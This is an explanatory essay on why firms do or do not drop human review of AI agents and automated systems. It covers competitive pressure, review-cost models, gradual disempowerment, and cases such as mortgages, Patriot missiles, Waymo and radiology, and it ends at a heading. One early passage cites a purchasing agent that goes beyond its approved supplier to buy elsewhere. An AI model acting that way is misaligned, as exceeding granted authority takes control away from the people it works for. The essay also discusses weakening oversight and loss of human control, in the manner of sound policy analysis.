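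These rules work within a single mandate. If 50 employees each sign a mandate for $1,000, the firm has authorized $50,000, even if no one intended that. A firm-wide ledger could fix this too.

More seriously, the limits count money spent rather than money lost. If $199 worth of boxes collapses and ruins $20,000 worth of glassware, the purchase has still passed every payment check. Only a test of the boxes would have protected the glassware. An agent can also exceed its authority while saving money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier, after which the agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. A list of allowed payees would block a purchase from that seller.

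And a test measures only what someone thought to test. The firm might load a sample box with weights, approve it, and discover in August that damp warehouses soften the cardboard. Proponents can reply that the firm will then add a humidity test, which is how engineering standards usually grow. This is a good reply for failures that recur, but the firm can't learn whether a test predicts the outcome until the outcome arrives, so the first round of learning is still slow. Later rounds are fast, which helps a firm that buys boxes every month much more than one that builds a factory every 20 years.

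Unlike a person, an AI reviewer does not lose concentration, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model. Proponents would choose a different model for the reviewer, give it information the agent lacked, such as customers' complaints about damaged deliveries, and have people audit a sample of its approvals. Firms can measure how much these steps help by planting errors that the agent is known to miss.

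The substitutes also have to repay the cost of building them. The Forum post points out that 50,000 kinds of decision might need 50,000 separate engineering efforts if each system is as specialized as a spam filter. Most of those decisions would be too rare to recover the fixed cost, F. General-purpose agents make that cost considerably easier to recover, because thousands of firms can share one payment protocol or sandbox design. But someone still has to work out what a good result looks like for each kind of decision and write the test for it.

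## The view that competition will force delegation regardless

A firm may not have time to wait until agents are reliable or until someone has built the right tests and limits for them. If a rival lets its agents act alone and wins business by doing so, the careful firm has to do the same or shrink. People who hold this view expect firms to drop human review of open-ended work even where errors are expensive, slow to appear and hard to undo.

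### How review could disappear

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a deliberately speculative story about how competition leads companies to delegate more to AI. At first, people check their AI systems' work carefully. After months or years in which they find nothing to correct, firms remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". A company whose AI has produced good targeted ads from detailed descriptions then realizes it can just ask for a new campaign. Because this goal is open-ended, the company may also give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist delegating this much lose out to their competitors.

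The company in this story relies on a good record in a narrow task to justify handing over a much broader one, which is the mistake Kahneman and Klein warned about. Hendrycks argues that competition rewards this mistake, at least for a while.

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* imagines software that recommends business decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, trade mainly with one another and eventually need nobody else. The story ends the same way in Critch's other versions, one in which engineers are automated before managers and another in which banks keep up. Critch calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it continues regardless of who carries out each step, as a group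 walking to a restaurant keeps going when one member wanders off, so one company's restraint would change little.

These are stories, so they can't show how likely the outcome is. They also combine three pressures that work differently: lower cost, faster response, and the replacement of cautious firms by others.

### Lower cost

Pressure to cut costs, the most obvious kind of competitive pressure, cannot by itself make a firm drop review that saves more money than it costs. In the earlier example, reviewing a $200,000 contract costs $500 and prevents an average of $10,000 in losses, so a rival that drops review ends up $9,500 worse off per contract on average.

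The rival may not find out for years, however, if errors are rare. Suppose an unreviewed agent makes a $20 million mistake in one contract out of 1,000, and the firm signs 40 contracts a year. Review would prevent an average loss of $20,000 per contract. But a firm that skips review has an 82% chance of going five years without such a mistake, and meanwhile it saves $500 per contract and looks better run.

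Review may also become more expensive as agents improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon that if a firm pays reviewers for accurate results, the payment needed to keep them careful rises as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose reading a contract properly costs the reviewer $50 in effort and catches every error. If 10% of contracts are wrong, the bonus for each contract that turns out well must be at least $500 ($50 / 0.1). If only 1% are wrong, it must be at least $5,000, because a reviewer who skips the reading will still collect it 99% of the time. Reviewing a $200,000 contract would then prevent only $2,000 in losses on average, less than the bonus. The paper proposes a payment scheme that could ease this problem by keeping the cost finite however accurate the AI becomes.

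Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them, because people get less practice at the work itself. If so, the firm loses less by dropping review, as it does when reviewers defer to the agent.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general theory around this imbalance. The cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. They predict that firms will find it privately rational to use agents whose work nobody has verified. Automating junior jobs makes reviewers scarcer, because future reviewers learn their trade in those jobs. The prediction depends on verification staying expensive. People who expect automatic tests and AI reviewers to do most of the verification would dispute that.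 Catalini and colleagues reply that AI reviewers share the agents' blind spots, which creates false confidence.

### Faster response

A faster rival can change the result of the review test by raising d, the cost of delay. Suppose it takes two days to review one of the $200,000 contracts. If every buyer takes two days, the delay costs nothing and the firm should keep review. Then a rival's agent starts accepting suppliers' offers within a minute. The firm now loses one offer in five during review, and each lost offer would have earned it $50,000, so d rises to $10,000. Review now costs $10,500 in total and saves $10,000, so the firm should drop it, even though its agent makes as many errors as before.

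If all the buyers delegate, none has a speed advantage, but all of them still bear the errors. The pressure to delegate also depends on buyers gaining something by answering first, and they don't when a quote stays valid for days.

Firms can also review some actions and not others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual formula for the cost per action when an agent takes a share a of its actions without review:

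T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h × a(1 + βa)

Here c_r is the cost of reviewing an action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the firm should review either everything or nothing. If errors spread and h is less than c_r, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c_r − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 1. With a review cost of $3, an expected harm of $1.50 and β at 1.5, the firm should leave a third of the actions unreviewed. If a faster rival adds a $3 cost of delay to each review, that share rises to 100%. Modest competitive pressure can thus take a firm from reviewing most actions to reviewing none.

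### Replacement of cautious firms

Review can become rarer even if no manager decides to drop it. Hendrycks borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He applies them to AI systems, but they also fit firms' review policies. Suppose firms with review and firms without it each start with half of an industry. If those with review grow at 3% a year and those without it at 8%, the firms without review will have 72% of the business after 20 years.

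*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict oversight will face a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. It also predicts that investors will move money toward companies that depend less on people, because AI systems work without rest and can be copied cheaply. But the paper does not estimate how large the disadvantage would be. A $500 review adds 0.25% to the cost of a $200,000 contract, which most firms could bear for years, but few could afford to lose every fifth deal to a faster competitor. The argument is therefore strongest in markets where the fastest firm gets the business.

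### A game between two firms

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how two firms could both drop review and regret it. In each cell, the first number is Firm A's earnings and the second is Firm B's.

| | B reviews | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A drops review** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. Dropping review is better for A in both cases, so it "dominates" keeping it. The same is true for B. Both firms therefore drop review and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it.

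Now suppose any firm that drops review has to pay 5 for its errors. If B keeps review, A earns 10 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. If B drops review, A earns 6 by keeping it and 3 by dropping it. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping review, whatever the other does. Both keep it and earn 10, even though the agents are no more accurate than before and competition is just as fierce.

If the charge is below 2, each firm is still better off dropping review whatever its rival does, and if the charge is above 3, each is better off keeping it. Between those values, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the industry could settle with one firm keeping review and the other dropping it.

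Timing also matters. If managers discount future costs by 15% a year, a charge of 5 that arrives seven years later counts as 1.9 today, and both firms drop review again. The result of competition therefore depends on who pays for errors and how soon.

Two firms that compete year after year might also keep each other from dropping review. If each threatens to drop review permanently once the other does, the first to drop it earns 3 more that year but 2 less in every later year. Keeping review is then more profitable as long as firms value next year's earnings at 60% or more of this year's. But each firm would need to be able to tell whether its rivals really review, which is difficult with two firms and much harder with 50.

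### A formal model of excessive automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes a similar trap with any number of firms. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves s in wages but reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ, because workers who lose their jobs buy less. All N firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. Integrating AI gets harder as a firm automates more, at a rate k. A firm maximizes its own profit by automating a share (s − ℓ/N) / k of its tasks, whereas the firms' joint profit is highest when each automates a share (s − ℓ) / k, provided both shares are between 0 and 1.

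The paper's illustrative values can be scaled to a wage of $100 per task. AI does a task for $30, so the saving per task, s, is $70. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their wages and spend half of their income in the industry, so the demand lost per task, ℓ, is $35. With seven firms and k at $100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss in demand. The gap between the two rates widens as the number of competitors grows.

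Foresight doesn't help, because each firm does best by automating more, whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement fails for the same reason. Of the six policies in the paper, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. In this example the tax would be $30, the part of the $35 loss that falls on other firms. A tax on profits doesn't change which choice is best, because it reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion.

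The harm in this model is lost demand, and the model contains no errors or reviewers. Its logic applies to errors only when other firms bear much of the damage, as when one company's scandal makes customers distrust the whole industry. It does not apply when a box order ruins the buyer's own glassware, because the firm that skipped the review bears the loss. Another recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, covers companies racing to develop general AI, not companies deciding how closely to check their agents, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

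### Customers, insurers and courts

Competition can also make errors costly. Customers can leave a careless firm, insurers can charge it more, and courts can make it pay damages. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on verification, because agents' output will be cheap and results that someone will take responsibility for will be scarce. Some firms might sell insurance against their agents' errors. In the two-firm game, if customers paid an extra 4 to a firm that kept review, keeping it would be the dominant strategy even without a penalty.

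But customers see the price and the delivery date long before they see the errors, and they rarely know whether a person read a contract. Courts are slow and uncertain. If a firm has only a one-in-three chance of having to pay the 5, the expected charge is about 1.7, too little to make review worth keeping. In Critch's story, it could be hard to bring a case against companies that also supply a great wealth of cheap goods.

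Insurers are better placed to deal with delay, because a premium makes the firm pay this year for a loss that may come much later. But insurers have to estimate that loss first, and there are few past claims involving a new kind of agent, so slow feedback hampers them much as it hampers managers. Liability insurance also covers only what the firm would owe, which may be far less than the total harm.

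### Rules that bind every rival

A rule that requires all firms to review their agents' decisions would punish careless firms and also stop them from gaining speed by skipping review. In the contract example, if every buyer had to review an offer for two days before accepting it, buyers would no longer lose deals by waiting, and d would return to zero. Both firms in the game would earn 10 rather than 8, so they would have good reason to ask for such a rule.

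Kulveit and colleagues reply that regulators may not keep up, and that employers of people already face wage rules, safety standards and payroll taxes that mostly don't apply to AI systems. Critch imagines countries loosening their rules to attract automated companies, until stricter countries have to follow. A government can apply its rules to anyone who sells in its market, so this argument applies less to firms that need local customers. Governments would find it harder to make sure that human reviewers do more than click "approve".

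### Gradual disempowerment

More broadly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions people would use to resist could also weaken. Kulveit's short version, in a later post titled *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, is that societies serve human interests largely because people are extremely useful to economies, states and cultures. If AI systems replace people in those roles, that reason disappears.

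In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, people lose the wages they spend and the power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states do today. Companies can meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Remedies can create new dependence, because a state that supports everyone with the proceeds of AI gains economic power over the people who are supposed to control it. The paper concludes that the loss of human influence could become irreversible, even if no AI system seeks power, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

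Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) calls this one of the smarter arguments of its kind but asks when humans were ever in control. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize against technologies they fear, sometimes before those technologies arrive, and this could slow or reverse delegation. Jedlička's historical comparisons make resistance plausible, but they don't show that it would succeed.

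Firms could also drop review without people losing control of the economy. If agents do what their owners want, a board could let an automated chief executive make every business decision and still decide how to spend the profits. Competition might also push the board to stop approving major decisions, because a firm that waits for a weekly board meeting would lose deals to rivals whose executives act without consulting anyone. But an annual vote on dividends delays almost nothing, so shareholders would have little competitive reason to give it up.

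## Do the five conditions explain where full automation happened?

People who expect human review to last and people who hope to build the five conditions for AI agents both assume that the conditions explain which decisions firms fully automated in the past. If that is right, we would expect firms to have fully automated the decisions that met the conditions and no others. The table gives rough ratings for four kinds of decision that firms automated early.

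| Condition | Card authorization | Electronic trading | Online ad auctions | Airline seat control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | yes | yes, for many strategies | yes, while the page loads | weak |
| High volume | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small bounded loss | yes, per payment | small, but poorly bounded | yes, often under a cent | yes, at most a fare |
| Fast outcome feedback | days to weeks | seconds to days | seconds for clicks, longer for sales | weeks or months |
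| Standardized inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only high volume and standardized inputs get a plain yes in every column. Trading losses are usually small, but a faulty program can lose a firm hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour.

Airlines, an example in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2005, fit the five conditions less well than their prominence in the literature suggests. An airline has to decide how many seats to sell cheaply and how many to hold for later passengers who will pay more. Under a rule that Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published in 1972, it should accept a $200 booking as long as the chance of later selling that seat for $500 is below 40% ($200 / $500). Software can recalculate the limits overnight, so there is little need for speed. The airline finds out only at departure whether it held back too many seats, and it may never learn about customers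 who saw the price and left.

### Mortgages

A mortgage differs even more from a card payment. A lender can lose tens of thousands of dollars on one bad loan, and a borrower may pay for years before defaulting. Yet by 2002 lenders were making about two thirds of American home mortgages through automated underwriting systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006).

Underwriting means judging whether a borrower is likely to repay. In the early 1990s, loan officers still did most of it by hand. They relied heavily on guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. A refinancing boom in 1992 and 1993 overwhelmed the loan officers, and the average loan took two months to close.

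*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how lenders automated part of mortgage underwriting. Freddie Mac released its Loan Prospector system in 1995. For most conventional loans, it returned either "accept" or "caution", and a person had to underwrite a "caution" loan before it could qualify. Some lenders ran every application through Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's rival system, Desktop Underwriter, and had staff review only the ones it did not accept. The software took over risk assessment, but people still gathered documents and closed the loans.

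*Automated Underwriting*, a draft paper by Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), reports how Freddie Mac's staff tested that judgment on nearly 1,000 loans made in 1993 and 1994 and bought under an affordable-housing program. Underwriters had rated the loans by hand. The researchers ran the 1995 version of Loan Prospector on the same loans and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. Borrowers whom the software accepted and the underwriters had doubted fell that far behind at about a fifth of the average rate. For those whom the underwriters had accepted and the software marked "caution", the rate was 1.75 times the average.

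Combining the paper's figures shows that all the loans the underwriters had accepted went bad at 1.03 times the average rate, and all those they had doubted at 0.96 times, so their ratings were no better than chance. Freddie Mac had an obvious interest in this finding. The sample also left out applicants the lender had turned down, and the underwriters may have been most useful in spotting those.

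If reviewers add nothing, the left side of the review test is zero whatever the size of the loan. Even a useful reviewer had to save more money than the review cost. Gates and colleagues cite a Fannie Mae estimate that automation cut the cost of making a loan by as much as $1,500. If a default costs $50,000, a $1,500 manual check is worthwhile only if it prevents defaults on at least 3% of the loans checked, which is hard to do when the software has already rated those loans as safe.

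The time needed to decide on a mortgage application fell from days or weeks to minutes, according to Gates and colleagues, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the average time from application to closing fell by only about four days. Borrowers no doubt liked closing sooner, but a four-day delay does not make a mortgage lose its value.

Freddie Mac made up for slow feedback by building its models on the records of millions of past mortgages. Waiting years to see how a new loan turns out matters less if it resembles loans from ten years earlier. Past records don't fully explain the automation, though, because two early systems did without such models. Desktop Underwriter at first mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines, and the lender Countrywide derived the rules of its 1993 system by observing expert underwriters. Both companies could automate because underwriters already worked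 from fairly standard information and criteria.

Old records also couldn't be used to predict how the new rules would affect the housing market. Loan Prospector let many people borrow more relative to their income. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that adopting it increased lending at high multiples of income by about 10%, and that house prices rose faster in areas where early adopters did more of their lending. A person checking loans one at a time would not have caught these effects either.

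### Ship and missile defenses

Some weapons have fired without a person's approval for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among those that can do so under defined conditions. Phalanx uses radar to detect objects rushing toward a ship and shoots at them automatically. Defense One (2025) points out that this is less likely to harm bystanders in open water, so the setting limits the loss.

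In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air and missile defense system cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the manufacturer adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, crews were told not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

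In 2003 Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. After the Tornado, commanders put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the units were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

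By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements in that war were friendly-fire shootdowns. Whether that record justifies waiting for approval depends on how many people an enemy missile would kill. Suppose waiting lets a real missile through, which kills 40 people on average, while firing at a friendly aircraft kills two. Firing at once then saves lives on average if the chance that the target is real exceeds about 5% (2 / 42). If most missiles would land in empty desert and the average one would kill only two people, the chance has to exceed 50%. Nine of the 11 targets were real, or 82%, which is above both thresholds.

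The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units, still took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley, who had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, reported in 2017 that similar limits were still in place, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The arithmetic doesn't include the effect on pilots of having to fly near a weapon that might kill them, or the possibility that better training would have prevented both accidents.

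Being able to stop the shot doesn't amount to much review either, because missile crews lose vigilance just as pilots and plant operators do. Hawley writes that an automated weapon in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

U.S. rules for autonomous weapons include some of the conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems are exempt if they defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers only weapons aimed at equipment, which is one way to limit the harm from an error. The directive's wording may have changed, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum ordered an update in June 2026.

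An error in missile defense can cause a large loss, and 11 engagements in a war are too few to learn much from. Crews still use the automatic mode because a person would often respond too late. That reason holds only if the system does better than a crew that responds too late, which is a far lower standard than a bank would set for its payment software.

### Driverless taxis

Nobody needed driverless taxis in this way, because human drivers were available and most rides ended safely. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, removed the drivers anyway. It was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In September it reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

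Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% lower. The comparison adjusts for the parts of each city where the cars drive, and it uses crash reports that companies must file with federal regulators, so other researchers can check much of it. But it covers only five metropolitan areas, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars rely on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

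The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even if there had been no deaths in 271 million miles, the rule of thumb from the discussion of earned autonomy would show only that the death rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit is close to the average for all American driving.

Waymo also removed the driver before it could have had strong evidence from real crashes. The human drivers used for comparison have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the same rule, a fleet would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it does better. An early comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million driverless miles. The company describes its crash data as a retrospective check and uses a safety case, a structured argument based on several kinds of evidence, to decide whether the cars are ready.

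A human driver looks like an expensive form of review on the figures now available. Serious crashes have occurred at a rate of about 3 in 271 million miles. If each one costs the company $10 million, a driver who prevented all of them would save about 11 cents a mile. At $25 an hour, in a car that averages 15 miles an hour, that driver would cost $1.67 a mile. The loss from one crash is still enormous, but crashes have become rare enough that the average loss per mile is small.

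People are still involved in the operation. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator data to show that cars stopped for help from the company's remote staff about four times per 100 rides between July and September. Banks similarly refer suspicious payments to staff, but a car can't wait for remote help when a child runs into the road, so it has to brake by itself.

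Waymo can also limit where the cars go, and in 2026 it suspended freeway driving for more than two months. Because it runs the service, it cannot blame a crash on a careless employee at the wheel. California requires driverless car companies to show they can pay at least $5 million in damages. This requirement gives them a strong reason to test their cars and gives injured people someone to sue.

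### Necessary or sufficient

These cases show that none of the five conditions is strictly required. Lenders automated mortgage decisions without a pressing need for speed or quick feedback, and militaries automated missile defenses that rarely fire. An error in any of the three cases can do serious harm. Self-driving cars operate on city streets, where their input does not come in fixed fields, even with a good map.

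The review test explains the cases better than the five conditions do. Underwriters prevented few losses, a missile crew's delay could be fatal, and a driver in each taxi would cost more than the crashes that driverless taxis still have. But the test can fit almost any case if someone chooses the error rates and costs after seeing the result, so it is useful as an explanation only where these have been measured. There are such measurements for mortgages and taxis, but far fewer for the Patriot missile system.

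The five conditions are also not sufficient for full automation. Line calls in tennis and ball-strike calls in baseball are both quick and frequent, and errors usually do little harm. Cameras that measure the same thing every time can check both kinds of call immediately. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. Major League Baseball, which had tracked pitches electronically for well over a decade, kept its umpires in 2026 and let players challenge a limited number of calls. Something besides the conditions explains the difference, probably what players and fans wanted from the game. Hospitals also kept their radiologists, even though scans arrive in large numbers and in a standard digital format.

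### Law and liability

Perhaps the law determines which decisions firms automate, and the five conditions explain little. Ivanov analyzes the choice partly from the perspective of legislation, which plainly matters for driverless taxis. In August 2026 California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion to an area covering 18 counties, including places around Sacramento and San Diego, though the cars' driving had not improved that month. Similarly, the Air Force issued an order restricting the use of Patriot while the missiles and software stayed the same.

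Liability also helps explain mortgages. A lender that sold a loan to Freddie Mac passed on much of the risk of default, and for some loans the sale depended on using Freddie Mac's software. A loan officer who overruled an "accept" might therefore have been protecting Freddie Mac's money at the lender's expense. This lowers L, the firm's own loss in the review test, even though the loan is just as large.

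The best-known legal limit on full automation is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An automated choice of which shoe advertisement to show someone would normally fall outside the rule.

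But Article 22 has exceptions. A firm may use a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it. Firms that rely on a contract or consent must let people ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result, but the original decision is still fully automated. Reviewing decisions only on request can cost far less than reviewing all of them. If reviewing a loan application costs $100 and 5% of applicants ask for a review, the lender pays an average of $5 per application.

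Law therefore explains some differences well, especially those between places and between weapons, but it explains ordinary business decisions much less well. No law requires a person to approve an order for packaging, yet companies have mostly kept people in charge of choosing suppliers. Legislators also respond to the five conditions, as the exemption for time-critical attacks shows, so it is hard to separate the effect of a law from the effect of the conditions that led to it.

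### A list drawn from successes

A deeper problem is that writers compiled the list largely by looking at decisions that companies had already automated. Suppose that 80 out of 100 automated decisions have standardized inputs. This supports the explanation only if standardized inputs are less common among the decisions that people still make. If 800 out of 1,000 of those decisions also have them, firms have automated 9% of the decisions with standardized inputs (80 / 880) and 9% of those without (20 / 220), so the condition makes no difference. If only 200 of the 1,000 have them, the figures are 29% (80 / 280) and 2% (20 / 820), and the condition looks important. The automated decisions are the same in both cases, so studying them more closely can't show whether the condition matters.

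Failures are also easy to leave out. A company that abandons an automated system after a year is unlikely to appear in an article about how well such systems work. Some failures, such as Australia's automated welfare debts, are too large to ignore, but they tend to appear in the literature as scandals rather than as evidence about speed or feedback. A fair test would include failures, because an organization's decision to remove people doesn't show that it was right to do so.

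Automation can also create the conditions that seem to explain it. Traders need to act within a fraction of a second largely because other traders use machines that do. Advertising auctions take place while a page loads because software made it possible to sell each view separately. Someone rating advertising against the five conditions in 1990 would have seen salespeople selling magazine pages weeks ahead, with thousands of dollars at stake in each deal and no quick way to tell whether an advertisement had worked.

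## Why radiology kept its radiologists

Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Knowable Magazine, he expected computers to replace radiologists within five years.

The forecast seemed reasonable. Scans were already digital, hospitals produced huge numbers of them, and radiologists checked many of them for the same thing, such as a suspicious lump in a lung. Researchers could also test software on scans that experts had labeled. In 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since matched that result for hundreds of diseases, at least on benchmarks.

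Hospitals kept hiring radiologists even as the number of AI models for radiology grew. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Mousa counted over 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale, and Knowable Magazine put the number at about 1,050 by early 2026. Use of AI has grown less than the number of models. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* (Seth, 2026) still puts the share at roughly half.

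A radiologist still looks at nearly every scan, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. These facts have different explanations, and most of the proposed causes help explain only one of them.

### Different hospitals, different scans

A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when it is tested on scans from other hospitals, according to Mousa. Hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers often don't discover the drop before they sell a product. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Training collections also tend to leave out blurred, dark or ambiguous images, so the models learn mostly from easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as hemorrhages because they leave bright streaks in the image.

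Radiology's inputs are less standardized than they look. The amount field in a card payment means the same thing at every bank, but the brightness of a patch on an X-ray depends partly on the machine and on how the patient was standing. Ultrasound images are even less standardized, because ultrasound has no standard viewing planes.

A hospital can deal with this by testing the software on its own scans and retesting it after buying new equipment. That adds a fixed cost at every hospital, which slows automation but doesn't rule it out.

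### One question at a time

Most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, but those diseases account for a minority of American scans. A program that only looks for lung lumps can't finish the report on a chest scan, because the same scan may show a broken rib.

This obstacle is shrinking. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program that detects several kinds of abnormality, including lung lumps and collapsed lungs. It is reportedly one of the first such products built from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to software that drafts whole radiology reports. This status gives a company faster access to the regulator, but not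 permission to sell the product. Aidoc's software received it in June (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*), and a competitor, Harrison.ai, announced in November that its software had received it too.

### Approval, liability and payment

The FDA requires much more of software that works without a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that the tool performs as well as products already on the market. For an autonomous tool, the maker must show that the software will reject any scan it can't read reliably, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

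IDx-DR, one of the few products to meet this standard, checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its makers standardized its inputs by restricting which patients and photographs it accepts. It accepts only adults who have never been diagnosed with such damage, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it stops and refers the patient to an eye specialist.

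Malpractice insurance is another barrier. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Mousa found that standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign its reports might have to pay for every mistake itself, which would raise L, the firm's loss per error in the review test. The company behind IDx-DR avoids this problem by promising to compensate clinics for harm from the software's errors, as long as the clinics follow the label. Few other companies seem keen to do the same. A lawyer quoted by AJMC (2026) said that software firms usually face little liability, which leaves practitioners responsible.

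Payment rules have mostly rewarded hospitals for adding software to a radiologist's reading. In 2001 Medicare, the US health program for older people, began paying for computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). Radiologists got $7 more per mammogram for using it, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

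Newer payments follow the same pattern. *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* (Yesil, 2026) reports that hospitals can bill Medicare for two programs the FDA recently cleared to search existing chest scans for lung lumps and signs of heart disease. These payments cover an additional search of a scan and give hospitals no reason to remove the radiologist.

These rules explain much of the delay in the United States. But regulators and insurers were also responding to real failures, so the rules are not a cause separate from those failures, as a licensing monopoly would be.

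### What a second look is worth

Computer-aided detection could make radiologists worse at finding cancer. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who read mammograms with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. Many of the specialists seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

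In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives a hypothetical example in which a program finds 95% of the lumps on lung scans and radiologists find 90%. Langlotz says the radiologist will catch some of the 5% that the program misses, because people and machines make different mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.5% of lumps (5% × 10%). If the radiologist relies on the program and catches just one in ten of its misses, together they will miss 4.5%, and the hospital will gain little from paying a radiologist.

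### The Swedish trial

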